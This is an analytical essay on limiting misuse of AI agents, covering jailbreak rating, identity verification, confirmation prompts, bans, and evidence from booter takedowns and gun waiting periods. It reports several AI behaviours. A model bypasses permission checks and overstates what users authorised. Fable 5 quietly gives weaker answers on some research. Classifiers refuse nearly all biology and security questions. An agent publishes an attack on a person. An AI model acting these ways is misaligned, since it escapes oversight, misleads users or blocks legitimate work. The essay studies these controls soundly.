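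Anthropic has also drafted a scale that rates jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The rating adds up how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how little effort it takes, and how easy it is to find. Casual users would pick up the jailbreaks that take little effort and are easy to find. But a jailbreak that adds nothing beyond existing tools is rated 0, regardless of the other factors. In one of Anthropic's examples, a jailbroken model finds Log4Shell, a famous flaw from 2021, and the jailbreak is rated 0 because every scanner now detects that flaw.

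That makes sense if the attacker can use a scanner, but a bored teenager usually can't or won't bother. The man known as BabidiGhost took over more than a thousand servers through flaws that defenders already knew about. For such people, the relevant comparison is with what they would have done on their own, so a jailbreak rated 0 could still give many beginners an ability they lacked.

### Letting verified defenders through

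Blocking penetration testing for everyone would leave defenders without help that attackers may get elsewhere. Anthropic and OpenAI therefore block fewer requests from people who prove who they are and describe their work. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three levels since October 2026. Defense Access covers work such as analysing malware and is open to individuals. Red Team Access covers authorised attacks on an organisation's own systems, and Specialized Access covers tests of critical systems such as power grids. Only organisations can apply for the last two, and Anthropic reviews Specialized applicants together with the US government.

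OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber began in February 2026 with automated identity checks and later gained more levels, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models* describes. OpenAI now calls it Daybreak, with a Blue and a Red level. An individual who wants the lowest level of either programme has to do the following:

| | Anthropic's Defense Access | OpenAI's Daybreak Blue |
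|---|---|---|
| Payment | Paid plan | Paid plan |
| Identity | Government photo ID, possibly a live selfie | Identity check; nobody under 18 |
| Account security | Multi-factor authentication | A physical security key and a second secure way to sign in |
| After approval | Denial-of-service attacks, extortion, mass destruction of data and any openly malicious request stay off limits | Some blocks and refusals remain; the model Astra keeps its standard safeguards |

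A security professional can complete these steps in an afternoon and then wait for a decision, which Anthropic aims to give within two days. A teenager who wants to embarrass his school tonight would have to pay, show his passport, falsely claim to work in security, and still want to go ahead after the wait. OpenAI would reject him for his age alone.

An expert adversary could apply under a stolen identity or misuse a real job in security. Red Team Access therefore requires a small testing firm to have a business registration at least a year old and at least two testers with recognised certificates. The account rules address stolen credentials, which identity checks can't. OpenAI's physical keys prevent someone from logging in with only a stolen password, and from December 15, 2026 Anthropic will no longer allow long-lived access keys in Defense Access.

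Verification checks can go wrong. OpenAI found a technical error in its verification process, removed access from the affected Daybreak Blue accounts and asked their owners to apply again. Anthropic lets rejected applicants reapply after seven days, which is fair to honest researchers who submitted the wrong paperwork but also lets dishonest applicants try again.

### Confirmation, spending and running time

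Other controls apply while the agent is working. OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, asked for permission before purchases and required the user to watch while it did certain sensitive tasks, such as sending email. These checks protect mainly against careless experimenters, since someone who wants the damage will click "yes". If the gym user's assistant had warned him that it might cancel a stranger's booking and asked whether to continue, he might well have said no.

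People who are asked to confirm too many actions learn to approve everything, which is a reason to ask only before irreversible ones. But the software then has to recognise those actions, and the gym assistant mistook a real cancellation for a test. Agents can also bypass the check. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found rare cases in which the model worked around a broken permission system or overstated what the user had authorised, and very rare cases in which it started helper agents with permission checks switched off. These cases made up less than 0.01% of the monitored completions, and the model was trying to finish the user's task each time. An expert who writes his own agent software avoids confirmation requests, and a novice who installs somebody else's program, as MJ Rathbun's operator did with OpenClaw, may never see them either.

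Spending limits are poorly suited to stopping impulsive users. Such users may not want to pay much, but BabidiGhost's recorded model bill was only about $3 a day. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists Fable 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, where a token is a word or part of one. At those prices, $3 buys 250,000 input tokens and 25,000 output tokens. A limit below $3 a day would make agents nearly useless for ordinary programming. Spending limits are better at stopping an agent that its owner has forgotten.

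A limit on unattended running time would address the same problem more directly. Suppose a provider stopped every agent after four hours unless its operator pressed a button. MJ Rathbun published its attack on Scott Shambaugh about eight hours into a 59-hour run, so its operator would have had to press the button once before the attack and many times afterwards. That operator might have kept pressing it, but one who had lost interest would not. However, RAND's agent finished each exercise within an hour, and no such limit would affect an attack that short. An expert would also automate the button. And a provider sees only the requests that reach its own model, while MJ Rathbun's operator used models from several companies.

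### Records, bans and the police

Logging doesn't stop the user from doing anything, so it deters only people who know about it and think somebody will look. The newsletter item *Behold Mythos!* reports that Anthropic keeps business customers' data for 30 days for Mythos 5, Fable 5 and later models at least as capable, to help it manage misuse. Some customers are exempt. Monitoring also depends on the cloud service that runs the model. In October 2026, Anthropic wrote that Amazon Bedrock did not yet support human review of automated warnings.

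*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how Anthropic used the 832 banned accounts discussed earlier. Automated safeguards and human investigators found the accounts, 80% of which had misused the coding agent Claude Code. More than two thirds had used Anthropic's models to develop tools such as malware. The company then adjusted its classifiers to detect the behaviour of the most dangerous users, such as moving between machines inside a victim's network.

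The researchers picked accounts with enough detail to classify, and the median account had used 16 different techniques. Someone who made one harmful request on impulse would be unlikely to appear in such a sample. Investigators learn most about people who persist, and bans also work mainly against them. In the earlier calculation, closing an account after five refusals would cut a determined user's chance of getting through from 84% to 39%, but a casual user's only from 18% to 17%, because casual users have usually given up by then.

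That holds only if the banned user doesn't come back. A casual user may lose years of conversations and may need a new email address or phone number to open another account. An expert keeps spare accounts to use after a ban.

Reporting someone to the police is the only control here that reaches beyond the account, and the hardest to use well, because a company has to tell a threat from a fantasy, a novel or a bad mood. In June 2025 OpenAI banned a user in British Columbia whose conversations described gun violence. The company considered informing the police but did not, because it saw no credible and imminent plan. In February 2026 that person killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI later disclosed that the killer had opened a second account after the ban. The case involved no AI agent, and nothing suggests a sudden impulse, but both the ban and the decision on reporting failed.

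A lower threshold for reporting would produce more false alarms. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that one in 1,000 users who write something threatening means it. Police who visited all of them would make 999 needless visits for each useful one. An impulsive person may also act before anyone reads the warning, since the false tip to the Philadelphia police sat unnoticed in Anthropic's logs for weeks.

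### The cost to everyone else

Strict controls mostly stop people who mean no harm. When Fable 5 launched, its safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026). If the true share was close to 5% and one session in 10,000 was malicious (another invented figure), about 499 of every 500 interrupted sessions were harmless, even if the safeguards caught every malicious one.

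People in the affected fields saw rates much higher than 5%. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that an older model took over on about 8% of the tasks run by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, and that these were mostly science questions. Another tester, Vals AI, found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of questions about biology and computer security. A hospital's security team or a virology student could reasonably conclude that the company had dealt with misuse by blocking legitimate work like theirs.

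Anthropic has since narrowed the blocks. It says it consulted outside experts and retrained the biology classifier. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that biology blocks fell by about 85%, with virology and toxicology work of possible military or criminal use still barred. If the removed blocks were unnecessary, the first version was much too strict. Fable 5.1 also lets anyone look for flaws in source code, which defenders usually have, but still blocks looking for them in compiled programs, which is more typical of attackers. This is a good way to reduce the burden because it separates defenders from attackers by what they need instead of by what they say about themselves.

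Fable 5 announced its security and biology blocks, but for some AI research it deliberately gave weaker answers without telling the user. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the weaker answers to affect about 0.03% of traffic, and that critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. Hiding a block makes it harder for an expert to find a way around it by testing. A casual user probably wouldn't run such tests, so secrecy adds little protection against him, and it may lead an honest researcher to publish a wrong result.

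Verification reduces applicants' privacy, because they hand over identity documents and Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data. Some honest defenders will also not get in, because OpenAI's programme isn't available in every region and Anthropic considers a country's legal environment and whether an applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. Limiting identity checks to the most dangerous abilities spares most users this burden, and there seems to be little reason to require identity documents for ordinary tasks such as spreadsheet work.

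### Models without a provider

All these controls depend on a company running the model. Open-weight models can be used without that oversight, and they are only months behind closed models at hacking. Anything a provider blocks today may therefore be available without a block by next summer. On this view, strict controls inconvenience honest users and provide only a few months of protection.

A delay of a few months can still help if defenders use it. In the PHP case, researchers with closed models found the flaws first, so an attacker who gets an equally strong model half a year later finds fewer such flaws left.

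Casual users are delayed by more than the lag between closed and open-weight models, because they also have to get an open-weight model running. Running a large one at home requires expensive hardware, and renting a suitable server requires some knowledge and a payment card. The user must then choose a version without refusals, connect it to agent software and fix whatever stops it from starting. An expert adversary would accept a week of this work, but someone acting on impulse, such as a man furious with his former employer, may give up the same night.

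That protection lasts only until someone sells a ready-to-use agent, as booters did with denial-of-service attacks. In an invented example, providers turn away 1,000 casual users, and 2% of them, or 20 people, set up an open-weight agent themselves. If a website sold the same agent ready to use for $10, and 20% of the original 1,000 bought it, 200 people would have one.

The criminal chatbots on sale up to mid-2026 were mostly disappointing, but BabidiGhost's success with Hermes suggests that sellers could offer something better. A seller of such agents would need a website, a way to take payment and some advertising, all of which the authorities could find. They would have no such leads for a file that thousands of people have already downloaded.

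## Delays, warnings and policing: evidence from impulsive offending

Someone who downloads an open-weight model avoids a company's refusals and bans but is still subject to the law. The law relies mainly on the threat of punishment, which works poorly on impulsive people. A pupil who knocks a rival gamer offline gets the satisfaction immediately, while a visit from the police, if it ever comes, is probably months away.

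### Why later punishment deters so little

Economists use the term present bias for the habit of giving extra weight to whatever happens now. In a simple model, a person commits an offence if:

benefit − effort > β × (chance of being caught × penalty)

The benefit and effort come immediately, and the penalty comes later. β (beta) is the weight a person gives to later events. It equals 1 for someone who takes the future as seriously as the present and is lower for someone impulsive.

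Suppose the attack is worth 10 to the pupil, the effort is as bad for him as losing 1, and the penalty would be as bad as losing 200. The police have a 5% chance of catching him, so the expected penalty is 10. These figures are invented. The table compares what he gains now with the weight he gives the penalty.

| | Patient pupil (β = 1) | Impulsive pupil (β = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| As described | 9 against 10: holds back | 9 against 5: attacks |
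| Effort rises from 1 to 6 | 4 against 10: holds back | 4 against 5: holds back |
| Penalty doubles to 400 | 9 against 20: holds back | 9 against 10: holds back |
| Benefit arrives a day later | 9 against 10: holds back | 4 against 5: holds back |

In the last row, the pupil still makes the effort today, but the benefit now comes later, like the penalty, so β shrinks both. The attack is worth 0.5 × 10 − 1 = 4 to him. Without the delay, the impulsive pupil attacks whenever the benefit is above 6, while the patient pupil attacks only when it is above 11. The delay raises the impulsive pupil's threshold to 12 and leaves the patient pupil's at 11.

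A delay can still fail. If the pupil has to click again the next day and is just as angry, he faces the original choice of 9 against 5 and attacks. If his anger has faded and the attack is worth only 5 to him, he compares 4 with 5 and does not attack.

An agent reduces the effort, so it has the opposite effect to the second row. If it cuts the effort from 6 to 1, the impulsive pupil goes from holding back to attacking, while the patient pupil still holds back.

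Doubling the penalty works in this example only because the pupil knows he might be punished. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues note in *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) that many booter customers wrongly believe that using a booter is legal. Someone who puts the chance of punishment at zero will ignore a penalty of any size. Someone in a rage may not think about the future at all, in which case β is close to zero and only the effort and the benefit affect the decision.

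### Adverts that warned would-be booter customers

From late December 2017 to June 2018, Britain's National Crime Agency bought Google adverts warning people in the UK who searched for booters that denial-of-service attacks are illegal. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) compared attacks on British and American addresses before and during the campaign. Its counts came from decoy servers that booters unwittingly used to bounce traffic towards their victims.

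The slope of the British trend in attacks fell from 3.2 in 2017 to −0.1 during the campaign, while the American slope rose from 5.3 to 6.8, with both countries' figures scaled to start at the same level. British attacks stayed flat until August, then jumped and began to grow again. Vu and colleagues estimate that the adverts cost only a few thousand pounds.

British attacks levelled off but did not fall. Collier and colleagues infer that the adverts kept new customers out while existing ones carried on, as one would expect if warnings work mainly on people who are still undecided. Customers who switched to another booter would still have appeared in the count, so such switching can't explain why attacks levelled off. A switch to types of attack that the decoys don't record could explain part of it.

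Later campaigns have been less encouraging. Moneva and Leukfeldt (2023), in *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*, evaluated seven that ran in 2021 and 2022 in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway, Portugal and Sweden. They used data on about two million attacks to compare the trend in each country with that in similar countries without adverts. Five campaigns had no significant effect. Attacks fell by 36% in Portugal but rose by 30% during one of the Dutch campaigns. The adverts probably didn't cause that rise, since a country's attack count can vary considerably for other reasons.

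The data are so noisy that the study could have missed a useful effect. Judging by the published standard error, the first Dutch campaign could have had any effect from cutting attacks by about 24% to raising them by 46%. Many of the attacks also came from people who never saw the adverts. In one booter's records, only 48% of attacks on Dutch targets originated in the Netherlands. Stopping a fifth of those would have reduced the total by only about 10%.

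Moneva and Leukfeldt offer another explanation for the gap between their results and the British ones. During the British campaign, the National Crime Agency was also visiting young suspects at home and inviting them to workshops, so the adverts may not explain all of the British result. In January 2018 people saw the adverts about 12,700 times and clicked on them 517 times, which is modest for a campaign said to have halted a national trend. Adverts are cheap enough to be worth trying, but the evidence that they work on their own is weak.

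### Closing the shop

Taking a booter offline makes its customers look for another one, whether or not they worry about the police. Collier and colleagues modelled weekly attacks from June 2016 to April 2019, allowing for trend and season. Vu and colleagues studied the seizures of 2022 and 2023 using a similar method and four sets of attack data.

| Action | Fall in attacks | How long it lasted |
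|---|---|---|
| Hack Forums closes its booter section, October 2016 | 30% | 13 weeks |
| Police take down Webstresser, then the largest booter, April 2018 | 21% | 3 weeks |
| FBI seizes 15 domains and announces three arrests, December 2018 | 32% | 10 weeks |
| FBI seizes 49 domains, December 2022 | 20–40% | About 6 weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains, May 2023 | No clear change | – |

After an FBI agent telephoned its owner, Hack Forums, a large English-language hacking forum, closed the section where booters advertised. The closure took no booter offline, but it made booters harder for customers to find and compare. Its effect lasted longer than those of the other actions, which took longer to organise.

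The December 2022 seizures are the best evidence of how casual customers respond to an obstacle. They affected 48 booters, about half of those operating at the time. Twenty-five came back, half of them within 19 hours. Most kept their old name and changed only the ending of the web address, yet they drew 80–90% fewer visits than before. The customers seem to have been unskilled, since only about 2% of visits to the seized sites came through a service that hides the visitor's location. Of the 653,107 internet addresses that connected to a seized site, three quarters connected to only one.

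So a small obstacle apparently turned most visitors away from these sites, yet the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks. Vu and colleagues think that demand persisted and was met by new booters or other methods of attack, which would be displacement. The attacks may also have come mostly from a small number of heavy users, in which case the total could fall only slightly even if most users stopped. Suppose 900 casual customers order one attack a month each and 100 committed ones order 50 each. If every casual customer gave up for good, the monthly total would fall from 5,900 to 5,000, or about 15%.

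The second wave fits this explanation. All 11 booters that police seized in May 2023 returned, and visits to the sites that had survived the first wave or replaced those seized in it recovered after two weeks. Vu and colleagues take this as a sign that a smaller, more committed group of users remained. The estimated effect of the first wave on attacks is probably somewhat high, because attacks often dip around Christmas anyway.

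Payment problems had also put customers off. After PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, only 11% of the customers who had paid the booter vDOS through PayPal switched to Bitcoin, according to research cited by Collier and colleagues. This suggests that many people who will pay for an attack won't learn a new way to pay for it, though some of the other 89% may have gone to a rival that still took PayPal.

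A crackdown can also make people angry. After the Webstresser takedown, attacks on targets in the Netherlands rose by 146% and stayed high for four weeks, while attacks fell in most other countries. Collier and colleagues presume the rise was revenge on the Dutch police, who had led the operation.

The National Crime Agency has also set up fake booters, which let people register and then warned them about the law. They attracted about 7,000 visits in two months, and interest faded after roughly a week. According to Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters*, the larger purpose was to make customers suspect that the next booter they tried might belong to the police. In the model's terms, this raises the perceived chance of being caught. Vu and colleagues found more fear of arrest on Hack Forums than five years earlier, and much less talk of booters being legal.

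Police have continued with all these methods. In April 2026 they took down 53 domains and sent more than 75,000 warning emails and letters to suspected customers, according to The Brussels Times' *Europol-backed crackdown on DDoS-for-hire users targets 75,000 in global bust* (2026). The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities conduct cyber operations as part of global crackdown* describes new search adverts that American and Dutch agencies launched at the same time. In September the Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, a booter that had lost another domain in 2022, according to Greig's *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform* (2026). Its owners were evidently not casual offenders, and they had stayed in business despite four years of pressure.

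### Warnings on the screen

Search adverts sometimes reach people weeks before an offence. Criminologists have also tested warnings that appear during the offence. Maimon, Sobesto and colleagues (2014), in *Restrictive Deterrent Effects of a Warning Banner in an Attacked Computer System*, set up computers for intruders to break into, 86 in one experiment and 502 in another. Some displayed a warning banner to anyone who got in.

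The banner shortened break-ins, but it did not make them less frequent or make intruders leave at once. The reduction in length was statistically significant in the second experiment, which recorded 3,768 break-ins. On repeat visits, the effect was weaker if the computer had a fast connection, perhaps because such a machine is more useful to an attacker.

A later experiment used 300 internet addresses at a large American university, divided among 16 conditions (Crime and Justice Research Alliance, *David Maimon*). *Illegal Roaming and File Manipulation on Target Computers* (Testa, Maimon and colleagues, 2017) found that a warning made intruders with ordinary accounts less likely to enter commands. It made no difference to intruders with administrator rights, who control the whole machine. Warnings may work better on weaker attackers, but the type of account an intruder gets into is a poor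 measure of skill and doesn't measure impulsiveness.

Critics say that in all these experiments the researchers couldn't tell people from automated programs, a flaw that Moneva and Leukfeldt also mention. A threat has no effect on an ordinary program. If half the intruders were programs and the banner persuaded one person in ten to leave, the share of all intruders who left would rise by only five percentage points. The effect on people may therefore be larger than the experiments suggest.

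Warnings seem to work better on people who have not yet started. Moneva and Leukfeldt report that in an experiment with a "barely legal" pornography website, some of the warnings halved visits. *Factsheet Situational Cybercrime Prevention* (2021), from the Dutch crime research institute NSCR, describes the same result and calls it the only experiment of its kind on pornography. These visitors had only clicked once when they saw the warning, while an intruder had already broken into a computer.

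The experiment counted visits to only one site, so the other half of the visitors may have gone elsewhere, or come back the following week to a site without a warning. The site's description implies that it was just inside the law, so we learn little about people who are determined to find illegal images. The experiment is still the best evidence here that a single message can turn casual visitors back as they decide whether to enter.

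### Waiting periods for guns

Research on gun sales provides the best evidence on delay. At some point between 1970 and 2014, 44 American states (counting Washington, DC) made buyers wait before collecting a handgun, according to beSpacific's *Study*. *Handgun waiting periods reduce gun deaths* (Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin, 2017) used every change in these laws over that period to compare gun deaths in states that introduced a waiting period with deaths in states that had none. Waiting periods reduced gun homicides by about 17%.

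States that choose to pass such a law may differ from those that don't, for example because they are already trying to reduce violence in other ways. Luca and colleagues therefore also studied the Brady Bill, a 1994 federal law that imposed a temporary waiting period on some states. These states hadn't chosen the timing themselves, so the comparison is fairer. Gun homicides again fell by about 17%, and gun suicides by about 6%, according to *Waiting periods reduce deaths from guns, study suggests* (2017).

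A waiting period delays a gun purchase without raising the gun's price or the punishment for murder. A person who plans a killing a month ahead can still get a gun in time. The fall in deaths is therefore good indirect evidence that some killings depend on getting a weapon while the anger lasts, though it isn't conclusive because nobody recorded the buyers' states of mind. Pacific Standard's *New Evidence Shows Waiting Periods for Gun Purchases Can Save Lives* gives cooling off as the usual explanation, but adds that the wait may just let the opportunity for some crimes pass.

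The 17% refers only to gun homicides. If some people who had to wait used a knife instead, total homicides fell by less. Even if all of them switched to knives, some lives would probably be saved, because knives kill less reliably than guns, but the figure for gun homicides doesn't measure how often people gave up on the attack.

Waiting periods have a practical advantage over takedowns. Every new gun buyer faces the full wait, while a takedown no longer stops customers once they learn the booter's new address. However, a waiting period doesn't affect people who already own a gun, and a delay on access to AI agents would similarly not affect people who already have an open-weight model on their own computer.

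### Visits, diversion and the Mirai sentences

A home visit makes the consequence much more immediate. In August 2015, British police arrested six people who had bought attacks from the booter LizardStresser and visited about 50 others who had merely registered there. Registering is not an offence, so the officers could only explain that the attacks are illegal and harmful. In December 2016, an operation across more than a dozen countries led to 34 arrests, and police interviewed and cautioned 101 suspects.

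A police visit affects several parts of the present-bias rule. It shows a teenager that the police can find him, and it embarrasses him in front of his parents. The embarrassment is immediate, so β doesn't shrink it. A visit also suits someone who didn't know he was breaking the law. The National Crime Agency has observed that most young offenders stop after contact with the police, which fits this explanation. But many teenagers would have lost interest anyway, and the agency had no comparison group of offenders who weren't visited.

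Diversion schemes go further by steering young people with technical interests towards legal work in computer security, as Britain's Cyber Choices and the Dutch programme Hack_Right try to do. Moneva and Leukfeldt warn that rigorous evaluations of such prevention work are scarce. The schemes are probably better suited to curious beginners who want to improve their skills than to people who acted once out of boredom or anger, because a course in network security offers little to someone with no interest in networks.

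An American court gave the three men who created Mirai a form of diversion. In September 2018, when they were 21 and 22, the judge sentenced each of them to five years' probation and 2,500 hours of community service, and ordered them to pay $127,000. The service amounted to more than a year of full-time work, but the sentence was light for the United States. Collier and colleagues attribute this to the men's cooperation, which included helping the FBI's investigation, identifying other suspects and helping companies deal with attacks.

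In October, a court separately sentenced Paras Jha to six months of home confinement and another 2,500 hours of service for his attacks on Rutgers University, and ordered him to pay $8.6 million. His case is a good argument for using skilled offenders' abilities, but it applies poorly to novices, who have no expertise to offer the FBI.

Collier and colleagues write that Jha, Mirai's author, apparently published the source code because he feared arrest and wanted an innocent explanation for having a copy. If so, fear of punishment had also influenced him earlier, but it led him to make the malware available to everyone.

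Reports of the October sentencing coincided with a 40% fall in attacks worldwide that lasted eight weeks. The fall was much shorter in some countries, and other events disrupted the booter market around the same time. Attacks fell by 24% for three weeks after a British court sentenced a teenager over vDOS in December 2017. Across all the cases, Collier and colleagues found no consistent effect from publicised trials. We would expect this from the present-bias rule, since news of a sentence makes a distant penalty easier to imagine for a while but doesn't bring it any closer.

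### From booters and guns to agents

The booter findings apply most directly to sellers of ready-to-use attack agents, because the same pressure on websites, payments and advertising could work against them. The effect would probably fade within weeks unless the police kept up the pressure.

The analogy is weaker for warning banners. When an agent breaks into a computer, its operator may never see the banner, so a warning meant to frighten a person may not reach one. The agent might still stop if it takes the banner as evidence that its task is unauthorised, or it might work around the banner like any other obstacle. Researchers could repeat the banner experiments with agents fairly easily, since they would have complete logs of what each agent read and did.

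A warning from the company that hosts the model is more likely to reach the operator. The pornography experiment is the nearest parallel, because in both cases the message appears after one easy step and before any harm. Such a warning would suit people who don't realise that a request is illegal, but would probably have less effect on someone who wants revenge on an ex-partner and knows it's wrong.

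The gun research is only an analogy, but it suggests trying a delay where agents now ask for a simple confirmation. A company could hold certain high-risk requests until the next day, but it would also have to make the operator come back and confirm that he still wants to go ahead. If the hold ended automatically, the agent would start an attack that a man had ordered in a rage, even though he might by then be asleep and no longer angry.

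Delaying an AI agent's help also creates problems that a gun shop's waiting period doesn't. A hospital under attack can't wait until tomorrow for help with its own network, so a company would need exceptions for verified defenders. Users can also switch to a competitor in minutes, whereas a gun buyer may have to travel to another state. A delay at one company would therefore displace more offenders than the same delay across the whole industry.

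Direct tests of warnings or delays on people trying to misuse AI are hard to find. *Safety Nudges* (2026) tested live warnings for chatbot users, but the warnings concerned risks to the users themselves, such as false information and flattery. Participants generally liked the tool and found warnings most helpful when they identified a specific problem and fitted the conversation. Thirteen participants described at least one warning as wrong, irrelevant, overcautious or inconsistent, and 13 complained that warnings were too frequent, badly timed or distracting; six made both complaints. People who learn to ignore these warnings may also ignore warnings about breaking the law.

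*Taming Toxic Talk* (2026) comes closer to misuse. It had a chatbot talk to Reddit users whose comments moderators had removed as toxic. The chatbot was instructed to be kind and to help users understand why their comments were inappropriate, and the study tested whether these conversations led to fewer toxic posts. Unlike participants in most uplift trials, these users had broken a rule. But the chatbot reached them after the offence, so the study can test whether they reoffend, not whether a warning would have stopped them the first time.

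AI companies could run a more direct test on requests they already block. They could randomly give users a plain refusal, a refusal with a short legal warning, or an invitation to ask again the next day, while still denying all of them the harmful help. The share who tried again within a week would indicate how many gave up. The companies would have to look for second accounts, and they still couldn't see who had switched to a competitor or an open-weight model. They could ask a sample of users what they did next, though people who went on to commit a crime would have a reason not to answer.
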